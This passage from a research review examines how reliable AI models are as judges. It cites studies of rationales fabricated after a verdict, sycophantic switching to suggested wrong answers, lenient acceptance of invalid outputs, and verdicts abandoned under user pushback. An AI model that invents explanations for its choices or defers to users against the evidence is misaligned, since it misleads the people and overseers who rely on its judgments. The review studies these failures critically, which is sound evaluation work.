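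The team also cut a rationale off at successive points and sampled 100 answers from each. The probability of the final answer fluctuated for most of the text and then jumped at a single point, rather than rising gradually. Neither result shows whether the rationale led to the decision, because a rationale written to defend a decision would also agree with it.

A better test changes something that should be irrelevant and keeps the answers the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases from the same model, so neither deserved to win, and the prompt allowed the judge to declare a tie. When a simple prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges almost always named a winner and gave reasons for preferring it. Because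 the output format put the verdict first, the explanation could only justify a choice the judge had already made.

The team then told the judges that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software, sometimes with the labels switched. They conclude that judges rewrite their explanations to suit the labels even when the verdict stays the same, but the measurements make this hard to assess. Changes in the explanations scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical, 1 means opposite, and unrelated texts would fall near 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict are unlikely to have been so far apart.

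The measure of whether explanations matched the labels has a similar problem, because at most about 43% of explanations were closer to the description the label favored than to the opposite one, and chance alone would give roughly half. If the judges were following the labels, switching the labels should also have moved the verdicts toward the newly favored side, but with the simple prompt they hardly moved that way. The study reports no confidence intervals. It gives good evidence that judges invent reasons for preferences between equivalent texts, but much weaker evidence that labels determine those reasons.

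Tapwal and colleagues also tried making the judge collect its evidence first. The judge quoted passages that bore on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and could not change these notes afterward. It then used only the notes to score the summaries and choose between them. The judges now declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs.

When the team padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted toward it by 0 to 2 percentage points if the prompt fixed the evidence in advance. The shift was 4 to 11 points with the simple prompt, and 9 to 14 points with a prompt that listed the same four criteria but did not fix the evidence. More elaborate reasoning therefore made the judges more susceptible to padding unless the prompt fixed the evidence first. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few verdicts left to shift, so the figures don't show how well fixing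 the evidence works when one summary is better.

### Less sycophancy, but harder to see

Reasoning can also change how a model responds to a user's opinion. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, all from early 2025 or before, on about 3,000 questions with right answers and about 3,000 on matters of opinion. The models answered the questions themselves rather than judging answers. The team first recorded each model's choice with no suggestion, then added a sentence saying that either the user or a Stanford professor favored a different option. The table shows how often, in percent, each model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one.

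| Model | User's suggestion, direct → reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |

Five of the six models became less sycophantic when they reasoned, some by a wide margin, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more sycophantic. Across all questions and both kinds of suggestion, reasoning removed agreement in about 8,500 cases and introduced it in about 3,200, of which more than 1,300 were Claude's.

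Some of the improvement came from models switching to an option that was neither their original answer nor the user's suggestion. Llama did this 31% of the time when it reasoned, compared with 4% when it answered directly. The study counts these cases as free of sycophancy, but the new answer could easily be wrong.

When a model did adopt the suggested answer, its rationale often didn't reveal why. On questions with right answers, the most common flaw was a rationale that supported another option, or none, but concluded in favor of the suggested one. Less often, a calculation error, such as GPT-4's wrong sum in the bookstore case, or an invented fact led to the suggested answer. On matters of opinion, the rationale typically listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks.

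Rationales written after a suggestion had about the same length, vocabulary and tone as those written without one, so someone skimming them would have had difficulty telling them apart. Even when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the rationale usually didn't mention the suggestion. The abrupt conclusions may be a better warning sign, since only 2 of the 100 wrong answers that Zhu and colleagues examined contradicted their own rationale. But the two studies used different models and chose their cases differently, so this comparison is only tentative evidence.

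The team also estimated which answer three of the models were leaning toward at ten points in the rationale, using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into word probabilities. The models often leaned toward the suggestion before writing anything, but less so when the prompt asked for reasoning. When reasoning introduced agreement, the models leaned against the suggestion at first and moved toward it as they wrote. Because the team sorted the cases by their final answers, they were bound to find some movement toward those answers. Still, the result suggests that a rationale can help produce a sycophantic answer and isn't always a justification for one the model had already chosen.

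### The missing experiment

None of these six studies trains the same judge once with a rationale objective and once with a label objective, then compares how often each version accepts wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but their models solved problems instead of judging answers. The others change the prompt or reasoning mode of a finished model, or compare a trained judge with the model it was trained from. These studies therefore do not test the hypothesis's central claim.

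The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would start from a base model with no preference training, so that any new leniency had to come from the experiment. They would collect several thousand questions, each with a presented answer known to be right or wrong, in equal numbers. A teacher model would write a rationale for the correct verdict on each one. From this material they would train four judges:

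- one on the verdict alone
- one on the verdict followed by the rationale
- one on the rationale followed by the verdict
- one on the rationale followed by the verdict, and then on the approval of a rater who doesn't know the right verdict

All four training sets would need the same questions and the same share of acceptances. If the researchers discarded a bad rationale, they would have to drop its question from all four.

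Researchers include a judge that gives its verdict before its rationale to separate the effect of training on rationales from the effect of reasoning before the verdict. Like the judge trained on verdicts alone, it has written nothing else when it gives its verdict. Any difference between the two judges must come from learning to write rationales, because neither has a rationale to read at the time of the verdict.

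The researchers would then test every judge on new questions, half of them with wrong answers, and report both error rates. The results in this table are invented. In it, d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion.

| Possible result | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts alone | 80% | 70% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Trained on rationales, more lenient | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 1.41 | −0.58 |
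| Trained on rationales, more careless | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

The hypothesis predicts the lenient judge, whose accuracy is only 2.5 points lower but which accepts 45% of wrong answers instead of 30%. The careless judge makes more mistakes of both kinds, which would suggest that rationales distract from the verdict without biasing it. Under the proper-scoring objection, neither change would occur in the judges trained only by imitation if training reached the minimum of the loss.

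The test would need about 1,400 wrong answers per judge to detect a fall from 70% to 65% in the share rejected, or fewer if all the judges saw the same answers. The researchers should train each judge several times from different random starting points, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by a few points. To measure calibration for the judges that reason first, they would sample many rationales for each answer and use the share that accept it as the judge's probability that the answer is correct.

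Repeating the test with "I'm fairly sure this is right" added to each prompt would show how much of any leniency is deference to the user. If only the judge trained on a rater's approval became lenient, the problem would be rewarding rationales that people like, and developers could keep training judges to imitate good rationales.

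## How often judges accept a wrong answer

Measurements of finished judges show how lenient they are, and sometimes why, but not what training did to them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then marked each feedback comment valid or invalid. Human experts also labeled every comment written by six of the models. Of these 5,973 comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid. About four in five of the invalid comments gave wrong advice, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

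Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, at 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, at 83.8%.

### Less accurate than accepting everything

Take a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and suppose that 92.5% of comments are valid, roughly the share in this study. Its accuracy is

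$$0.925 \times 0.96 + 0.075 \times 0.25 = 0.907.$$

The judge's approval is weak evidence that a comment is valid. Of the comments it accepts, 6.0% are invalid, compared with 7.5% of all the comments, and two-thirds of those it rejects are valid. Neither its accuracy nor its total looks alarming, because most of the comments are valid. A program that accepted every comment without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time, and the judge reports that 94.4% are valid, which is only about two points too high. On a set where only half the comments were valid, the judge would accept 85.5% of the whole set.

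A judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would mark only 81.0% of the comments as valid, so the judge that catches the most errors gives a much worse estimate of overall quality. The largest error by any single judge in the study was also an underestimate. That judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, compared with the experts' figure of 92.8%.

### Missed errors or a low bar

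A judge can have a low TNR because it is poor at detecting errors or because its threshold for accepting comments is low. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). A true positive rate of 96% and a TNR of 25% give a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21, so this judge is both rather poor at telling valid comments from invalid ones and very lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45, so by this measure it is stricter but no better at spotting errors.

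The leniency model in *Judging the Judges* gives a different answer. If P_c is the chance that a judge applies the criteria correctly and P₊ is the rate at which it otherwise says "correct," then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \mathrm{TNR} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

Adding the two equations gives P_c = TPR + TNR − 1. For the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, P_c is 21% and P₊ is 95%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they are 37% and 74%, so it is both better at recognizing errors and less lenient. Researchers can't tell from a single pair of rates which model is right. They would need each judge's confidence in its verdicts to see how both rates change with the threshold for acceptance.

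*Judging the Judges* estimated these two probabilities in 2024 for models grading answers to trivia questions. The last two columns follow from the equations.

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
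| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74.1% | 93.9% |

These judges had a reference answer, which helps explain why their P_c is so much higher than in the feedback study. They also had to reply with one word, so writing a rationale can't have made them lenient, though their earlier training could have. JudgeLM, the only strict judge in the table, was trained on GPT-4's scores and reasons. That is evidence against the hypothesis, but JudgeLM was trained to score pairs of answers, so this task differed from its training.

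Some apparent leniency is a disagreement about how specific an answer must be. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those the annotators considered under-specified. One such answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth," leaving out the last three numerals. A judge could reasonably accept this answer even after detecting the omission.

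The feedback study gives some evidence that judges can't detect certain errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges. If each judge had missed 75% of invalid comments independently of the others, all 14 would have missed only 1.8%. Either some errors are hard for every model to detect, or the models share a looser standard than the experts.

The study can't rule out deference either. The prompt told the judges that a teaching assistant had written the feedback, although it warned that the comments might be invalid. It also asked for a written analysis before each verdict. Jain and colleagues did not repeat the test without mentioning the teaching assistant or without asking for the analysis, so the low TNR shows agreement bias on this task but not its cause.

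### Vetoes and corrections

A simple majority vote, which accepted a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid, misjudged one model's share of valid comments by 14.8 percentage points. Much of this error came from formatting problems that left 9.7% of the judges' verdicts missing or unreadable, because each missing verdict counted against the comment. After the team repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the vote still rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments.

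Jain and colleagues then tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. The largest error fell to 2.8 points. The veto accepts 95.5% of valid comments (TPR) but rejects only 30.9% of invalid ones (TNR). Its estimates are close because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out. In a set where 92.5% of comments are valid, it wrongly accepts 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects 4.2%.

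The mistakes cancel out when 93.9% of comments are valid, and for five of the six labeled models, between 92.8% and 95.4% of comments were valid. For a model with 70% valid comments, the same veto would give an estimate of 87.6%. The team used the labeled data to choose the threshold of four, so another task would need its own labels.

The second remedy estimates each judge's error rates and corrects for them. Let g_i be the share of valid comments from model i. Applied to judge j, the earlier formula for the acceptance rate becomes

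$$P_{ij} = g_i \cdot \mathrm{TPR}_j + (1-g_i)(1-\mathrm{TNR}_j).$$

With 14 models in both roles, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns (14 shares and 28 error rates). An optimizer searches for the values that best fit the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from the experts' labels where those exist. The labels are needed because each judge's acceptance rate is linear in the share g, so without them, raising all the shares and adjusting the error rates to match can fit the data equally well.

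Without labels, the correction was off by as much as 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, it did as well as the best vote. With labels for five models, which took about 200 hours of work, the error fell to 1.2 points.

The paper describes this as a twofold improvement over the veto, but it compares an average error with a maximum error. Calibrating on five of the six models leaves only one to test, so the correction's 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The correction is still more accurate, because even its worst result with five labeled models beat the best vote. However, the six models were so similar that guessing the average of the other five, without using any judge, would miss by only 2.3 points on average.

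The correction also assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR stay the same whichever model it judges. Suppose a new model makes more obvious mistakes, so that the judge with rates of 96% and 25% now rejects 35% of them. If 92.5% of the model's comments are valid, the judge accepts 93.7%. Solving the equation with the old rates gives

$$g = \frac{0.937 - 0.75}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = 0.89,$$

which is more than three points too low. The small denominator magnifies any change in the judge's behavior. Using many judges averages out their separate quirks, but it doesn't help if they all find the new mistakes easier.

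The rates do seem to vary, judging by the study's own figures. If the veto's overall TPR and TNR had applied to GPT-4, it would have overestimated that model's share of valid comments by 5.4 points, but its largest error for any model was 2.8 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs.

A more basic limit on voting is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. In *OSReward*, the majority vote of the three best judges was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting can't identify which one.

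### Other tasks and newer judges

In the feedback study, a true negative rate of 25% on 453 invalid comments has a margin of error of about four points, so sampling error can't explain the low rates. The study covers one coding task and models released up to mid-2025, so rates may differ for other tasks and newer models.

In 2026, *OSReward* tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer or phone. Three people labeled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots along with the agent's written reasoning and actions. The table shows percentage results for all attempts and for a harder subset of 284.

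| Judge | All: successes accepted | All: failures rejected | Hard: successes accepted | Hard: failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

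Most of the 27 judges were lenient, but the two most accurate were nearly balanced and a few were strict, so a TNR below 25% is not typical of judges. Some judges did fall that low on the hard subset, but the team chose that subset's attempts mainly from cases on which the human annotators had disagreed, and favored failures that looked like successes.

*OSReward* attributes the judges' leniency to the agent's account of its work, which often ends by claiming success. When the team removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the prompt, 22.7% of verdicts changed, about three times as many as when they changed the screenshots. But the removal also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the account helped the judges more often than it misled them. To show that the claims of success cause wrong acceptances, the team would need to remove only those claims and count the wrong acceptances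 again.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and saw the correct answer to each. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. A longer prompt with principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure reduced that share to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed. Giving the judges less reasoning effort made no difference to either measure.

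The models differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored answers from a related model.

The high accuracy suggests that judges make few mistakes when they are given the right answer. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the judge setups agreed on it, so a wrong answer that all the judges accepted would count as correct. In the feedback study, all the judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

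The share of a judge's mistakes that are wrong acceptances also depends on how many of the answers it judges are wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the mistakes by its three best small judges were wrong acceptances, and describes this as a bias toward accepting. But a judge that judged 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones correctly would produce the same figure if 60% to 65% of the answers were wrong.

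### Changing who is speaking

To separate deference from general leniency, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change who gives it. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) did this with 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. In one version, the judge said whether a statement was correct, such as one claiming that "the correct answer" to a question was that humans did not land on the moon in 1969. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and the judge said whether Speaker 2 was correct. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

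| Judge | Right answers accepted, statement → speaker | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 19.7% → 32.7% | 1.11 → 1.13 | +0.30 → −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 9.6% → 21.5% | 1.47 → 1.48 | +0.57 → +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 24.1% → 35.6% | 1.33 → 1.38 | +0.04 → −0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 20.3% → 22.2% | 0.45 → 0.43 | +0.61 → +0.55 |
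| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 16.5% → 14.5% | 0.49 → 0.41 | +0.73 → +0.86 |

Adding a speaker barely changed the first three models' sensitivity but made them more willing to accept statements. Llama 3.1 8B, already the strictest with plain statements, became slightly stricter. All five models rejected wrong statements more often than they accepted right ones, so small judges aren't lenient on every task.

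The result shows that leniency depends on how the prompt presents an answer, but it is weak evidence of deference. Rabbani and colleagues call the greater leniency sycophancy, but Speaker 2 is not the user. The two questions also differ in wording. Calling something "the correct answer" claims more than saying a speaker is correct, because a question can have several acceptable answers, and this difference may explain some of the shift.

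Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, came closer to isolating deference. They showed four models arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, and asked whose behavior was more problematic. In some versions they replaced one editor's username with "Me" and changed nothing else. The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time when no one was "Me," 58.5% when the attacker was "Me," and 70.5% when another editor was. When the researchers hid the attack, the gap between the last two conditions grew from 12 to 16.5 points, so the models relied more on the label when they had less evidence.

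Two models accounted for most of the effect. When the attack was visible, labeling the attacker "Me" reduced blame by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. Results improved when another editor was "Me", mostly because a model that avoids blaming "Me" in a two-person argument has to blame the attacker. This improvement almost disappeared in conversations with six participants.

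This is the clearest evidence of deference among these studies, but the models may have been avoiding the word "Me" rather than deferring to the user. "Me" was also one of the answer options, and a model that chose it might seem to be blaming itself. When the models only had to answer yes or no to whether an attack had occurred, making the attacker "Me" changed the result by less than a point. A version that identified the user in the prompt but kept the usernames as options would distinguish between the two explanations.

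*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern in models acting as conversational partners. The models assessed the same conduct differently depending on whether the prompt attributed it to the user or an unnamed third party.

An answer shown to a model can also have more influence when it carries an authority label. In one experiment in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, models answered TruthfulQA questions with or without seeing other models' answers. Another model scored how strongly their replies endorsed a falsehood, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.142 when they saw no other answers, 0.255 when all the answers they saw were wrong, and 0.397 when those wrong answers also carried authority labels. The labels therefore added about as much to the score as the wrong answers themselves. These models were answering questions, not judging, but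 the same three conditions would work for testing a judge.

### Judges that prefer flattering answers

A judge that doesn't defer to anyone can still reward sycophancy in the answers it reads. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this as one of 12 biases in the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one and had a model rewrite the worse response to agree with or flatter the user. A second model checked that the better response was still better. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewrite.

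| Judge | Correct choices lost |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 38.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 45.4% |
| Auto-J 13B | 50.3% |

The three judges at the bottom all learned from written critiques or reasons, which fits the hypothesis, but they are also older and weaker than the others. JudgeLM chose the better response only 54.2% of the time before any flattery, and a judge that picked at random would lose half of its correct choices. Other features also swayed these judges easily. Auto-J, for example, lost 73.8% of its correct choices to longer responses and 75.1% to responses with more specific-sounding details.

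The Skywork judge is a reward model, so it learned from preferences and writes no rationale. It lost far fewer choices than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same family and size. Evidently, preference training doesn't have to make a judge favor agreement if the preferences are good enough.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that partly fills the gap in the training evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on verdicts alone and others on a teacher's reasoning, then trained them all as judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts. Across all 12 biases, the copy fine-tuned on verdicts alone lost 14.3% of its correct choices. The copies fine-tuned on reasoning lost 14.1%, 12.1% or 10.8%, depending on the teacher.

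Learning from written reasoning therefore didn't make these judges easier to sway. But the teachers' reasoning was meant to teach resistance to bias, and later training that rewarded correct verdicts could have undone any harm from the first stage. The judges also chose between two responses, so the experiment doesn't show how often each judge would accept a single wrong answer.

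## How judges respond when a verdict is challenged

If a judge changes its verdict after someone objects, the objection must have caused the change, because the answer being judged is the same. Challenging a verdict therefore tests deference more directly than measuring an acceptance rate does, but it tests deference to the challenger, who may want the judge to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Some changes are justified, because the challenger may know something the judge doesn't.

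### The same argument as a reply or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They then kept the questions that another model had answered differently, along with both models' written reasoning. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

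The first model then saw the other model's reasoning in one of two ways. In the follow-up version, it appeared as the user's reply to the first model's answer. In the side-by-side version, a new prompt showed both answers and asked which was correct. Both versions used the same question and arguments, so argument quality can't explain a difference between them. The table shows how often each model sided with the other model's answer.

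| Model | Wrong challenge accepted, side by side → follow-up | Right challenge accepted, side by side → follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3% → 27.5% | 41.1% → 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% → 23.5% | 39.7% → 49.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% → 20.8% | 39.7% → 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% → 66.5% | 73.6% → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% → 26.8% | 54.5% → 46.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% → 80.3% | 69.7% → 91.6% |
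| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% → 49.6% | 55.6% → 80.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% → 66.7% | 71.3% → 89.1% |
| Average | 31.1% → 45.2% | 55.7% → 66.4% |

Seven of the eight models accepted wrong challenges more often in the follow-up version, although DeepSeek-V3's difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini accepted them less often. Most of the average effect comes from the three Llama models, for which the difference was about 31 points, compared with about 4 points for the other five.

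Calculated from the averages, sensitivity (d′) is 0.64 side by side and 0.54 in the conversational follow-up, while the criterion (c) falls from +0.18 to −0.15. The models distinguished good challenges from bad ones almost as well in the follow-up, but they accepted challenges more readily.

The comparison only partly isolates deference. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyze both lines of reasoning, while the follow-up prompt only asked it to take the new reasoning into account and select an answer. Since most models defer less when they reason first, the lack of an instruction to analyze in the follow-up could account for part of the gap. A follow-up also shows the model which answer was its own.

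The wording of a challenge mattered even more than its placement. When the challenge gave an answer without reasoning, the models adopted it 24.1% of the time if a formal prompt asked them to assess it, and 84.5% of the time if the user wrote "The answer should be C." A model might take the blunt version as a correction from someone who has the answer key. But the models also accepted the blunt version more often than a complete argument in the formal style, which succeeded 56.1% of the time.

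### Nine judges under pushback

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, challenged models that were acting as judges from the start. The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was harmful, whether a text was toxic or written by AI, and whether a reply to a political question hedged. Each task had a version with a yes-or-no verdict and a version with a five-point scale.

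The team recorded each judge's baseline verdict and then made changes that carried no information, such as repeating the question, adding a random string or reversing the order of two arguments. These changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The team then challenged the verdicts with scripted pushback, either once or over ten turns, ranging from mild doubt to a claim that several reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another model wrote each new challenge in response to the judge's latest reply.

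The paper reports that judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against the adaptive model. It presents these as ranges across judges, but they match its averages for different tasks. The 25% to 71% range comes from the seven yes-or-no tasks under the claim of consensus, the strongest scripted challenge. Averaged over all 14 tasks, judges changed 44% of their verdicts in response to that claim and 19% to 22% in response to each of the three milder challenges.

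A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be easy to sway. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge under meaningless changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts, but sustained pressure changed 44%. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found the same pattern in two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which compared 100 pairs of responses. Repeating the prompt changed 1% of their verdicts and a neutral request to reconsider changed none, but a challenge in favor of the other response changed 49%.

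Meta's rates are high partly because the team chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. When the team repeated the test for one of the yes-or-no safety tasks on 100 unselected items, scripted pushback changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the selected items. The rate for the adaptive model stayed at about 70%, so sustained argument also worked on ordinary items, at least in that task. As the paper points out, most judges in use today give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the 2% to 9% figure is more relevant to them.

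### Why most changes are for the worse

When a judge in the Meta study changed its verdict under scripted pushback, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label. The share was 70% when the judge faced the adaptive model. The paper concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but these percentages depend heavily on how often the judge's initial verdict was correct.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out the arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions. Let a be the share of verdicts that are right at first, h the rate at which the judge reverses right verdicts, and b the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

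$$\Delta = (1-a)\,b - a\,h,$$

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A judge that is right 90% of the time must reverse its wrong verdicts more than nine times as often as its right ones to gain anything from being challenged.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and, when challenged, reverses 12 of those and 8 of the 20 it got wrong. Then 60% of the changes are for the worse, and accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. But the judge reversed 40% of its wrong verdicts and only 15% of its right ones, so it responded to the merits. If it had reversed verdicts at random, 80% of the changes would have been for the worse. Unless we know the judges' starting accuracy, we can't tell whether Meta's 56% to 63% reflects useful reassessment or none at all.

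Dutta and Moharir report that their judges initially agreed with human preferences on 68% of pairs. When challenged, the judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't. As a result, 64% of the reversals were for the worse, close to the 68% expected if the judges had reversed verdicts at random.

The same arithmetic explains why every kind of challenge in Kim and Khashabi's study improved accuracy. Their models started with about half the answers right, so a model became more accurate as long as it reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. At the average reversal rates after a follow-up, a model that started at 80% accuracy would drop to 57%.

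Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage containing the evidence. After the models answered, Tang and Lin told them that an assistant specialized in the field disagreed, without giving a reason. All five lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points, even though they reversed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Among four newer models tested on a smaller set, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to correct more answers than it made wrong.

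### Opposite directions on two scales

A judge that simply tends to agree would move toward whatever the challenger says. Every challenge in the Meta study opposed the baseline verdict, and both forms of a task used the same kinds of challenge. If such a judge's starting verdicts were similarly divided on both scales, its changes should therefore tend in the same direction on both.

When judges changed a verdict after a challenge, the direction of the change often depended on the scale. Yes-or-no verdicts tended to move toward the stricter label, such as "unsafe" or "toxic," while ratings on the five-point scale tended to become more permissive. In one safety dataset, 61% of the yes-or-no changes were toward "harmful," compared with 22% of the changes on the five-point scale. However, two of the yes-or-no tasks showed no clear lean, and judgments about whether a response refused a request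 tended to become stricter on both scales.

The team suggests that a five-point judge can become more lenient one step at a time, while a yes-or-no judge has to reverse its verdict completely. The timing of the changes fits this explanation. After one expression of mild doubt, yes-or-no judges had changed 14.0% of their verdicts and five-point judges 0.5%. By the tenth turn, the rates were 26.7% and 12.3%. The team also counted changes differently on the two scales, and did not count a move from 4 to 3 on the five-point scale.

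A difference in starting verdicts could also produce the result. If a judge initially calls 70% of items safe and reverses the same proportion of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts when challenged, 70% of its changes will be toward "unsafe." If the five-point scale makes the same judge stricter at the start, a larger share of its changes will be toward "safe," even if it is no more likely to change a verdict when challenged. Dividing the number of changes in each direction by the number of verdicts that could have changed that way would test this.

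In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response the challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict, so the challenge sometimes supported the verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the favored response slightly less often than after a neutral request. A simple pull toward agreement doesn't predict this result either. The judges must have switched away from the favored response about as often as toward it. For these two judges, a challenge seems to have made verdicts more likely to change without making the judges favor the response it supported.

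### When a judge should change its verdict

Bayes' rule gives the right response to a disagreement if the judge knows how reliable the other party is. Suppose the judge is confident in its verdict with probability p, and someone who is right with probability r disagrees. If their errors are independent and the other party is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, the new odds that the verdict is right are

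$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in its verdict, or odds of 4 to 1. If a person who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to 2.67 to 1, or 73%, so the judge should keep its verdict but state less confidence. If the person is right 90% of the time, the judge's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch. In general, the judge should switch only when the person's accuracy is higher than the judge's initial confidence.

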